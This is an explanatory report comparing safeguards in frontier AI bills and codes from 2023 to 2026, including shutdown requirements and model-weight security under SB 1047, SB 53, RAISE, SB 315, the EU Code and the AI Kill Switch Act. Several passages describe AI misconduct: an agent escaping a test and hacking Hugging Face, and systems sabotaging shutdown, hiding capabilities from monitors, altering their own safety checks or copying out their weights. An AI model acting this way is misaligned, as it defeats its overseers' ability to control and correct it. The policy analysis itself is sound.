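# Minimum safety measures listed in frontier AI bills and codes, 2023 to 2026

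## What counts as a required safeguard, and which texts list them

Frontier AI safety laws set out how developers of the most capable AI models must guard against severe harm. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what AI can do at the time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers make one by running a very large computation that adjusts billions of numbers, called model weights, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Since 2023 governments have moved from asking developers for promises to writing duties into law. Most of the resulting texts list specific measures, such as protecting the weights, testing before release, reporting incidents, and sometimes hiring an auditor or being able to switch the model off. Each item on such a list is a listed safeguard, as distinct from a general duty to be safe. How strict it is depends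 on its wording, which changed a good deal between 2023 and 2026.

### The voluntary lists of 2023 and 2024

The earliest lists had no legal force. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to have people inside and outside the company test their models for dangerous behaviour before release by attacking them (red-teaming), to share information about risks, to invest in security for unreleased model weights, and to let outsiders report vulnerabilities. The other four commitments covered labels for AI-made content, public reports on what models can and cannot do, research on risks to society, and the use of AI on large social problems.

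The UK government published "Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety" in October 2023, days before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It was longer and more technical than the White House commitments and had nine headings. One, responsible capability scaling, asked developers to decide in advance which levels of risk would trigger which precautions. Six covered measures also found in the White House commitments: red-teaming, information sharing, security of model weights, vulnerability reporting, marking of AI-generated content, and research. The other two added monitoring for misuse and auditing training data. The document presented all of these as practices to consider. The G7 countries published their Hiroshima code of conduct the same month. Its eleven actions include risk assessment throughout a system's life, incident reporting, security controls, technical standards and protection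 of personal data, in language general enough for almost any AI company to accept.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies went further by agreeing to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which eventually had 20 signatories. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it assesses and limits severe risks. Signatories also agreed to name thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. State laws later adopted the safety framework more than any other idea. The opening findings of California's SB 53, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), state that the major developers already publish such frameworks voluntarily but that not all of them report consistently enough.

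Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, was the only early American instrument with legal force. It used the Defense Production Act to make companies report to the federal government. A company training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to describe its training activities, who held the weights and what protected them, and the results of its red-team tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23 operations. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those as well. The order did not require developers to adopt any particular protection, and President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI texts up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that most state bills still take their computing threshold from the order.

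### The state laws and the EU Code

California's SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, had the strictest list of required safeguards of any bill passed by an American legislature. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm briefing, describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto.

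New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, exists in two very different versions. The legislature passed the first in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating a chapter amendment, a follow-up law that makes changes agreed between the governor and the legislature. The amendment repealed the entire earlier article and replaced it with a new one. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, shows how far the amendment moved the act towards California's wording.

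Illinois came next with SB 315, which passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, notes that no earlier state AI law had required independent audits. Similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts were still in progress when CSIS made its comparison.

| Text | Main dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Veto in September 2024 | None |
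| California SB 53 | Signature 29 September 2025 | In effect since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Passage June 2025; signature 19 December 2025; amendment 27 March 2026 | In effect from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Passage May 2026; signature 6 July 2026 | Most provisions from 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Publication 10 July 2025 | Voluntary; a way to show compliance with Article 55 of the AI Act |

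In the EU, the binding law and the detailed list of safeguards are separate documents. Article 55 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2025, gives developers four duties: evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*). The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes how a developer might meet them, and its Safety and Security chapter runs to about forty pages.

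Signing the Code is voluntary. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, but is still bound by Article 55. CSET also says the Code gives companies that sign a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators would assume that signatories comply with the Act. That seems to overstate the Code's effect, because Article 55 attaches the presumption to formal European standards and lets developers rely on a code until such a standard is published. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), who drafted the chapter, write in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Signatories get a way to demonstrate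 compliance that the Commission has recognised as adequate, and they have less paperwork.

### Which models and which companies

All of these texts identify the models they cover by the amount of computation used to train them. Computation is a rough proxy for capability, but a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. The state texts set the threshold at 10^26 operations, where an operation is a single addition or multiplication. SB 1047 defined a large computing cluster as one with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at full speed, would take a million seconds, or about twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations.

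The final text of SB 1047, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), also required the computation to cost more than $100 million at market rates. A model made by fine-tuning a covered one (training it further on additional data) was itself covered if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. As computing got cheaper, a run of 10^26 operations would have fallen below $100 million and outside the bill, even though the resulting model was no less capable. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing threshold, but not the cost threshold.

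The June 2025 version of RAISE kept both tests. It also covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained on a larger model's output, if their training cost more than $5 million (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). CSIS thinks this clause, which the amendment removed, was probably a response to the January 2025 release of DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model.

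SB 53 replaced SB 1047's test of model cost with a test of company revenue. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is one whose group had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Only large developers must have a safety framework. A start-up with little revenue and a model above the compute threshold must publish a short transparency report and report serious incidents, but has few other duties. Under SB 1047, the same start-up would have had every duty on the list. The amended RAISE Act and SB 315 copy California's compute and revenue tests. All three laws count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the compute total, so a model can pass the threshold after its initial training run.

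It is uncertain how many models this covers. CSIS, using May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI, counts three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Developers seldom publish the figures, so the real numbers may well be higher. The second group matters because the EU sets its threshold for systemic risk at 10^25. The EU's AI Office can also designate a smaller model that it considers dangerous, a power no American state official has. A draft of SB 53 would have required California's attorney general to report to the legislature on dangerous smaller developers, but lawmakers dropped that provision, and the enacted law says only that further legislation may be needed.

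### Which harms

The American texts aim to prevent catastrophic harm, which they define by casualties or financial damage. SB 1047 called this "critical harm" and included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included mass casualties or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with limited human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The bill put no number on "mass casualties" and also covered other harms of comparable gravity. RAISE, as passed in June 2025, defined the harm more tightly, as 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damages, through the same four kinds of weapons or through autonomous criminal conduct.

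SB 53 speaks of "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct amounting to murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
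- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful federal government activity and information that people can find elsewhere in much the same form. The New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act uses the same definition and adds that a fall in share prices is not property damage. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enacted form of SB 315, also repeats the definition.

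European law defines systemic risk without setting a minimum number of deaths. Under the definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, a systemic risk stems from a model's high-impact capabilities and significantly affects the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code requires signatories to examine four such risks in every case: the kinds of weapons just listed, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. They must also look for other systemic risks.

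If a model acting on its own crippled a state's payment network and caused $700 million of damage without hurting anyone, SB 1047 would have counted that as critical harm. The incident would not meet the threshold in any of the three enacted state laws, but a signatory of the EU Code would have to consider it under cyber offence. An AI-driven manipulation campaign before an election, however large, falls outside the American definitions unless it leads to one of the listed incidents.

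### Five grades of obligation

Two texts can name the same safeguard but require very different things. Nearly all the bills and codes include the protection of model weights, for example, but their wording sets five different levels of obligation.

| Grade | What the developer must do about its weights | Where such wording appears |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed measure | Keep a secure register of every device and location that stores them | EU Code, with room for substitutes |
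| Qualified duty | Put "reasonable" protections in place, appropriate to the risk | SB 1047 |
| Self-written duty | Write, publish and follow its own security practices | SB 53, amended RAISE Act, SB 315 |
| Disclosure duty | Tell the government what protects them | Executive Order 14110 |
| Optional | Nothing; the text only invites it to invest in their security | White House commitments |

The grades have different legal consequences when something goes wrong. Suppose a thief copies the weights of an unreleased model from a server that the developer had left off its register. Under a fixed measure, the gap in the register is itself a breach, and a regulator could have acted on it before the theft. Under a qualified duty, lawyers would argue over whether the developer's security as a whole was reasonable against a thief of that skill. Under a self-written duty, the outcome depends on the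 developer's own framework. If the framework promised a register, the developer has broken the law, and in New York it faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. If the framework promised something looser and the developer did that, it has complied. Under a disclosure duty, the developer is in breach only if it kept silent or misdescribed its security. If the measure is optional, the state cannot enforce it.

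Few texts use only one grade. SB 1047 imposed a qualified duty for model weights but a fixed measure for shutdown, since it required the capability to shut a model down promptly, without the qualifier "reasonable". RAISE as passed in June 2025 combined two grades. Developers wrote their own protocol, but it had to describe "reasonable" cybersecurity protections, so a regulator could object to the protocol itself as well as to a failure to follow it. The amendment removed "reasonable" and instead required developers to describe "in detail" how they handle cybersecurity. SB 53 adds a disclosure duty on outside evaluation, under which a large developer must say how far third parties took part in assessing a model, even if they took no part. For disclosures beyond its minimum, the law uses the optional form and calls them "encouraged, but not required".

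A grade describes a measure's wording, not its legal force. The EU Code has the most exact requirements for protecting model weights of any of these texts, down to the strength of the encryption, but no company has to sign it. As Samwald and colleagues drafted it, even a signatory may replace a named measure with another that achieves the same objective, if it justifies the change to the AI Office. SB 53 requires far less, but it binds every large frontier developer within its scope.

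## The ability to shut a model down

SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. CSIS ranks this among the bill's most controversial provisions, and no state has enacted a similar duty since. A July 2026 bill in Congress would also require companies to have this ability, and would let the federal government order a shutdown.

### What SB 1047 required

Under the final text, reproduced by AGORA, a developer needed "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before it started to train a covered model. A full shutdown meant stopping the training run, the model and all its derivatives, as far as the developer controlled them. Derivatives included exact copies, modified copies and copies built into other software. A developer therefore could not comply by closing its public service while an identical copy kept running in its research department.

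The bill set no deadline for "promptly" and prescribed no shutdown method, as the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* from the bill's supporters confirms. It required developers to be able to shut a model down but let them decide when they would do so. A developer's safety framework had to describe in detail the conditions for a full shutdown, and the developer had to implement the framework as written. A developer could have set a very high threshold, such as a confirmed attack, but it would still have had to defend the framework as a whole as reasonable care.

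Shutting a model down can also do harm if a hospital network or power company relies on it. The bill required developers to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. It did not forbid disruptive shutdowns or require developers to arrange a fallback for customers beforehand. Developers would probably have used the provision mainly in court, to explain why they shut a model down in stages.

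### How the definition narrowed

Legislators amended SB 1047 ten times between March and August 2024, according to the history printed with the final bill (California Legislature, *California Senate Bill SB1047*, 2024). Several of those amendments changed the shutdown clause.

The California Legislature's version of 8 April defined a full shutdown as ending the operation of the model, including all copies and derivatives, on every computer in the custody, control or possession of "a person". Since "person" meant any individual, company or other private organisation, the definition, read literally, required the developer to be able to stop copies anywhere. A developer was exempt from the shutdown duty for a model if it could reasonably exclude the possibility of hazardous capabilities and certified this under penalty of perjury.

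On 5 June the California Legislature amended the definition, replacing "a person" with the original developer and anyone operating a large computing cluster. It also exempted models that people had obtained under a licence open to anyone, which is how developers usually publish weights. Later that month an Assembly committee rewrote the definition again. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for its hearing on 18 June, gives two reasons: developers should be able to build the switch into the hardware that trains or runs a model rather than the model itself, and derivatives outside their control should not count.

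The same committee abolished the exemption for models without hazardous capabilities, partly because developers had to certify a model as exempt before it existed. The shutdown clause therefore applied to every covered model, though to fewer copies than in April.

The committee's wording also had faults, which remained in the California Legislature's text of 3 July. It defined a full shutdown as stopping "any of" the listed things, so a developer able to halt only its training run could have claimed to comply. The words "controlled by a developer" applied to derivatives but not to the covered model itself. The August amendments changed "any" to "all", applied the developer-control limit to both, and added the sentence about critical infrastructure.

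The August amendments also weakened the state's power to seek a shutdown. The June version of the bill had expressly let the attorney general ask a court to order a full shutdown, or the deletion of a model and its weights, after harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, reports that the amended bill no longer named either remedy. Courts could still have issued ordinary injunctions.

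### The objection about published weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot remotely shut down the copies people download, and often does not know who has them. Opponents argued that a shutdown requirement would therefore stop companies from publishing weights. The California Chamber of Commerce, whose letter the committee quotes, said developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models and might be liable for uses they could not control. The Chamber called the 5 June exemption hard to interpret and "altogether insufficient".

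Even before that amendment, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said in Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'* that the clause applied only to models in the developer's possession. The April text did not say this, so the Chamber had good reason to complain. By August the words "controlled by a developer" had settled the matter, and the supporters' summary explicitly states that no shutdown requirement applied to published weights controlled by other people.

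Some supporters of the bill disliked the result. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the bill had always meant this, but objects that published models get an exception because nobody can shut them down. Developers had to be able to shut down models whose weights they kept private, but not copies they had given away.

A shutdown clause probably could not have done anything else, short of banning publication. Developers last control an open model when they decide whether to release it, and SB 1047 dealt with that decision separately by prohibiting release if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable. The new wording did not resolve the Chamber's separate complaint about liability, because developers still had to take reasonable care that derivatives did not cause critical harm, whether or not they controlled them.

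### Which copies must stop: an example

Suppose a company trains a covered model and serves it online from its own data centres. It also licenses a copy to a large cloud company, which runs the model on its own machines under a negotiated contract. The developer then trims the model into a smaller one, which it serves itself and whose weights it publishes. Thousands of people download them. Later, the developer discovers a serious danger and decides on a full shutdown.

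| Copy | Text of 8 April 2024 | Text of 5 June 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online service | Must stop | Must stop | Must stop |
| Copy at the cloud company | Must stop | Must stop, because the host operates a large cluster | Must stop if the developer controls it |
| Small model on the developer's servers | Must stop | Must stop | Must stop |
| Small model on other people's computers | Must stop, read literally | Exempt, because of the open licence | Exempt, because the developer does not control it |

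SB 1047's definitions did not include "control", so it was unclear whether the shutdown duty covered a copy of the model held by a cloud company. If the contract let the developer disable the model remotely, the developer would presumably have controlled it. If the cloud company held the weights and only its staff could stop the servers, the developer could have argued that the duty did not cover that copy. That would have given developers a reason to write contracts that left them with less control, contrary to the clause's purpose.

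Whether the clause covered the small model also depended on how the company made it. A trimmed copy is a derivative, but a new model trained on the large one's output is not, so the clause would have covered it only if it passed the computing and cost thresholds itself. The final text counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million or the copy ran as part of other software. The $10 million condition looks like a drafting slip, since the July text didn't have it.

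### Out of the state bills, into Congress

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and Michigan's HB 4668 contain no shutdown clause. CSIS concluded in 2026 that the measure had "lost traction". It found little support for the idea among the companies and other groups that lawmakers consult, and noted that the clause went well beyond anything the EU's negotiators had considered for the AI Act. A developer can still promise a shutdown procedure in its safety framework, and the three enacted laws would require it to keep that promise.

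Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, after CSIS's comparison had ended in June. Two days before the bill was introduced, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken out of an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that no existing law guaranteed that companies could shut down their most powerful systems.

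The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing at American cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others through a hosted service or a programming interface and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to issue rules requiring these companies to be able to:

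- stop the system from running (in technical terms, stop inference);
- cut off its users;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or the department considers risky;
- shut the system down.

The department must also consider requiring steps short of a shutdown, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. This goes further than SB 1047's brief instruction about infrastructure, because it could require companies to prepare a fallback. However, the list does not mention training runs, which SB 1047 explicitly covered.

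The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of the listed actions after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had already happened, and the response would have to be proportionate. There are four kinds of covered incident:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down;
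- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only one of these has a minimum level of harm. The definition of loss of control includes a system changing its own safety restrictions without permission, which could describe anything from an agent taking over a server to a coding assistant deleting a check that was in its way. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) criticizes kill-switch proposals for leaving it unclear who decides, what stops and when a shutdown is justified. Lieu's bill specifies who decides but is much looser about when, so the proportionality requirement would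 have to be the main limit on the department.

A company under an order would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which the department would then verify. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and if the department didn't respond within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

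The bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. It covers only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The department could reply that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, and that an agent attacking another company has plainly left one. A sentence in the bill saying that it covers escapes from testing would settle the question.

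This bill also mostly excludes published weights, since it applies to companies that offer a model as a service. In an interview quoted in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu linked the bill's urgency to hacks by advanced models with closed weights. In late November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the end of the session. The FRONTIER, SAFE AI and MONITOR bills would also let the government suspend a model, and Chinese standards include emergency-control measures.

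### What a shutdown needs in practice

Shutting down a model on the developer's own servers depends mostly on organisation. The developer needs a current list of every place where the model runs, a control that can cut access and stop the servers, and someone on duty with the authority to use it. It also has to deal with agents in the middle of a task. Stopping the model prevents an agent from making further decisions, but programs it has already started on other computers may keep running. A drill is the only convincing test of these arrangements. Neither SB 1047's shutdown clause nor Lieu's bill mentions drills, although the department's rules could require one.

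A suspension in June 2026 showed that a company can withdraw a hosted model, but that withdrawing it from only some users is harder. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, Roll Call reports, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. Lieu's bill would require companies to be able to suspend individual users and patterns of use. A company that could not do so would likewise have to suspend everyone or no one.

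Shutting down a model disrupts the services that depend on it. If a bank's fraud checks or a hospital's scheduling run on the model, the operator needs a substitute that it has already tested. An earlier version of the same model is the obvious substitute, but it may share the fault that led to the shutdown. A developer will be more reluctant to switch off a model as more organisations build on it.

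A developer ordered to shut down a model can stop only the copies it still controls, not those that others run from stolen or published weights.

A model might also resist being switched off. The hardware controls the committee prefers help because a model cannot block a command that does not pass through it. They protect less well if the model can also access the software that manages the servers, or hide its activity from the people monitoring it. Lieu's bill makes interference and concealment grounds for an emergency order, but the order depends on someone detecting them. If the model has already copied its weights to another company's machines by then, the developer is in the same position as if the weights had been stolen.

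## Protecting model weights from theft

A shutdown order cannot stop a stolen copy of a model from running, so the bills and codes also try to prevent the theft of weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, explains that a thief can use the model without restrictions or monitoring. Lawmakers in California and New York and the EU Code's drafters all included a security clause, but they differed over who should decide how strong the security must be. For a time, the EU drafters based their answer on RAND's report.

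### SB 1047: reasonable protection against sophisticated attackers

Security was the first duty listed in SB 1047. Before starting to train a covered model, a developer had to implement "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" (final text, reproduced by AGORA). These had to be appropriate to the model's risks and prevent unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modifications after training. The duty also covered every derivative that the developer controlled.

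The clause also named "advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors" as the attackers to guard against. The bill defined an advanced persistent threat as an adversary with great expertise and resources that combines several methods, such as hacking, physical intrusion and deception. Security specialists mostly use the term for state-backed groups, although the definition did not mention states. A developer whose weights were stolen by a foreign intelligence service could not have argued that the law did not cover such attacks, but it could still have argued that its protections were reasonable.

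An inspector has little to check when a law requires only "reasonable" protections. SB 1047 partly made up for this by requiring developers to write a protocol describing how they would implement their safeguards, in enough detail and objectively enough for an outsider to tell whether they had complied. Developers also had to re-evaluate their protections every year. But the security clause set no level of protection against which a court could compare the measures in the protocol.

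### RAISE and SB 53: the developer's own description

When New York amended RAISE, it replaced the word "reasonable" in the cybersecurity clause with "in detail", which applies to the developer's description of its security rather than the security itself. A regulator can therefore object to an incomplete description, even if the protections are strong, but has much weaker grounds to object to poor protections that the developer describes fully and candidly.

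Under SB 53, which requires developers to describe their cybersecurity practices, the degree of protection also depends on what companies choose to promise. Some companies state their promises in terms of RAND's security levels.

### The five RAND levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and defined five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker a system can probably withstand.

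| Level | Attackers | Examples of measures added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, monitoring of all copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | A restricted software interface to the weights, two independent layers of security |
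| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups in most of their standard operations | Hardware limits on output, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

Each level sets a goal, which is to withstand a certain class of attacker, and a benchmark, which lists the measures RAND estimates to be the minimum for doing so. The experts largely agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3. They disagreed fundamentally about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND describes the benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

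As quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends security "generally aligned" with RAND's SL2 for models that could give a certain amount of help with weapons of mass destruction. It adopts RAND's goals but not the concrete measures. The review calls "generally aligned" vague. The recommendation would also be hard to enforce under SB 53, because California would have to show that the company's security was not generally aligned with a level that has no binding list of measures.

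### How the EU Code dropped the RAND level

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, open for comment until 15 January 2025, committed signatories to protect unreleased weights "in line with the RAND SL3 benchmark". The drafters said they specified a level because readers of the first draft wanted more concrete measures, and that they expected feedback on it. The draft also listed measures that each signatory's security had to include, and encouraged SL4 for companies that expected states to try to steal their weights.

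The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, open for comment until 30 March 2025, reported objections that the measures were too prescriptive. It turned the lists into illustrative examples and replaced the benchmark with "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent". However, it was stricter than the second draft on state attackers, because it required signatories that reasonably foresaw attacks by leading state-sponsored groups to implement security in line with SL4 or an equivalent.

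The final Code of July 2025 contains neither requirement. Under the chapter by Samwald and colleagues, each signatory defines its own "Security Goal", specifying the attackers its security should withstand. The goal must cover non-state outside attackers, insiders, and any other attackers the signatory expects, and must account for the model's current and expected capabilities. The Code still cites RAND's report, but only as an example of guidance with which a signatory may compare its measures when it reports to the AI Office.

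| | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required strength | RAND SL3 benchmark | RAND SL3 goal or equivalent | The signatory's own goal |
| Specific measures | Required lists | Examples | Required list, with substitutes allowed |
| State attackers | SL4 encouraged if expected | SL4 or equivalent required if reasonably foreseen | In the goal if expected |

The final Code roughly reverses the approach of the third draft, which set the goal and let the signatory choose the measures. The Code names types of attacker but not how capable they are, so "non-state external threats" could mean a hobbyist or a world-renowned criminal group, whereas SL3 clearly referred to the latter. A signatory that chose a weak goal would have to justify it to the AI Office in light of the model's capabilities, but the Office could not cite a minimum level in the Code.

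The final text is also narrower than both drafts, which protected unreleased "associated assets", such as the insights behind a training method, along with the weights. The final commitment covers models and their physical infrastructure. Insights are harder to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which adapts the five levels to them, points out that an employee can reveal some of them in a brief conversation. The final commitment also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already public, and it ends when the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

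### What the appendix requires

Appendix 4 of the final Code lists 25 security objectives in five groups and attaches at least one measure to each.

- General security is mostly ordinary office security: multi-factor login, strong passwords, a separate guest network, email filtering, rules for removable media and regular software updates.
- For unreleased weights, signatories must, besides keeping the register of storage locations, set up alerts for copying to unmanaged devices, encrypt the weights with at least 256-bit security and restrict entry to data centres. They may decrypt the weights only for legitimate use, and only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. Where appropriate, they must use confidential computing, in which special hardware shields data even while a processor is working on it.
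- For interfaces to the weights, signatories must authorise only the people and software that need access and check these permissions at least every six months. They must also review the software for weaknesses, harden it by methods such as limiting how fast data can leave, and keep down the number of people with less restricted access.
- Against insiders, they must run background checks, train staff to recognise threats and check training data for tampering. This group treats the model itself as a possible insider, so signatories must also run models in closed environments that make it harder for a model to copy itself out.
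- To test all this, they must stage attacks on their own systems, pay outsiders who find flaws, test the integrity of staff, install intrusion detection and keep a security team to respond.

The list does not match any one RAND level. Multi-factor login belongs to SL1, while confidential computing and integrity tests for staff first appear at SL4. The appendix leaves out the two independent layers of security that RAND expects at SL3. A signatory could therefore complete the list without knowing whether it had reached the level in the earlier drafts. Completing the list also may not satisfy the Code, because the measures must meet the signatory's own Security Goal.

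The second draft required frequent security reviews by an accredited third party, but the final appendix calls for independent validation only "if internal expertise is inadequate". This leaves each company to judge whether its own security team is competent enough.

### When a signatory may use another measure

A signatory may replace a listed measure but not the objective behind it. For example, the appendix requires companies to store encryption keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip built into a computer, to prevent unauthorised access to weights in storage or in transit. A company that keeps its keys in a separate, tamper-resistant device could probably show that it meets this objective. A company that stores the weights unencrypted in a locked building would find this much harder to show, since an employee with a key to the building could copy them.

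Under the Code, a signatory may depart from the list without asking permission first, for reasons such as its organisation or digital infrastructure. It explains how the substitute measure achieves the objective in its report on the model, which it must send to the AI Office before release. The Commission has been able to follow up by requesting information or access to the model since 2 August 2026, when its enforcement powers began, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

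*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study of seven American security regimes by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), describes a similar rule in the payment-card industry, whose standard sets detailed requirements but accepts alternatives that achieve the same objectives. They think detailed requirements work well there because the businesses handle similar data in similar ways. Frontier developers also resemble one another in many respects, so a common list is more plausible for them than for chemical plants, for example.

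Five of the 25 objectives have a further loophole because their measures, including encryption, confidential computing and outside reviews, apply only "as appropriate". A signatory that considers such a measure inappropriate can argue that omitting it does not depart from the list, so there is no substitution to justify.

### The case for and against naming a level

Naming a security level gives companies and regulators a common standard. RAND warns that organisations left to define their own security needs can reach very different conclusions, which matters more when a theft would harm the public. A common level also reduces the competitive disadvantage of spending on security, as Mitch and colleagues point out, provided that companies trust the regulator to hold their rivals to it. Google DeepMind's framework illustrates this competitive problem, since it recommends SL4 for models that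 could automate AI research but stresses that the frontier field as a whole must adopt it.

Supporters of a named level also argue that a regulator can check it, which is truer of RAND's benchmarks than of its goals. An inspector can go through the SL3 measures one by one, but checking the goal means judging whether a criminal syndicate or a disgruntled employee would fail to steal the weights. Mitch and colleagues found that such judgements are subjective and that regulators struggle to make them for large numbers of companies. The number of companies is less of a problem here because the Code's drafters expected its safety chapter to cover only a few.

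Benchmarks go out of date faster than goals. RAND expected its own advice on AI-specific defences to change rapidly, and *From Principles to Rules* (2024) notes considerable uncertainty about which of these defences work. Regulators do not always update their guidance promptly. Mitch and colleagues cite the Department of Homeland Security, which left its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants unrevised for more than a decade.

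Higher security levels are also expensive, partly because they slow research. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, but others called this unnecessary or unworkable.

The top level, SL5, may be unachievable. RAND judged it impossible in 2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) is a first draft of detailed requirements meant to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. It leaves open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

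SL3 was a more realistic minimum. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker's personal guess was that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. Companies do not publish their levels. If the guess is roughly right, the third draft's rule on state attackers would have been far more demanding than its SL3 minimum, because few frontier developers could credibly claim not to foresee such attacks.

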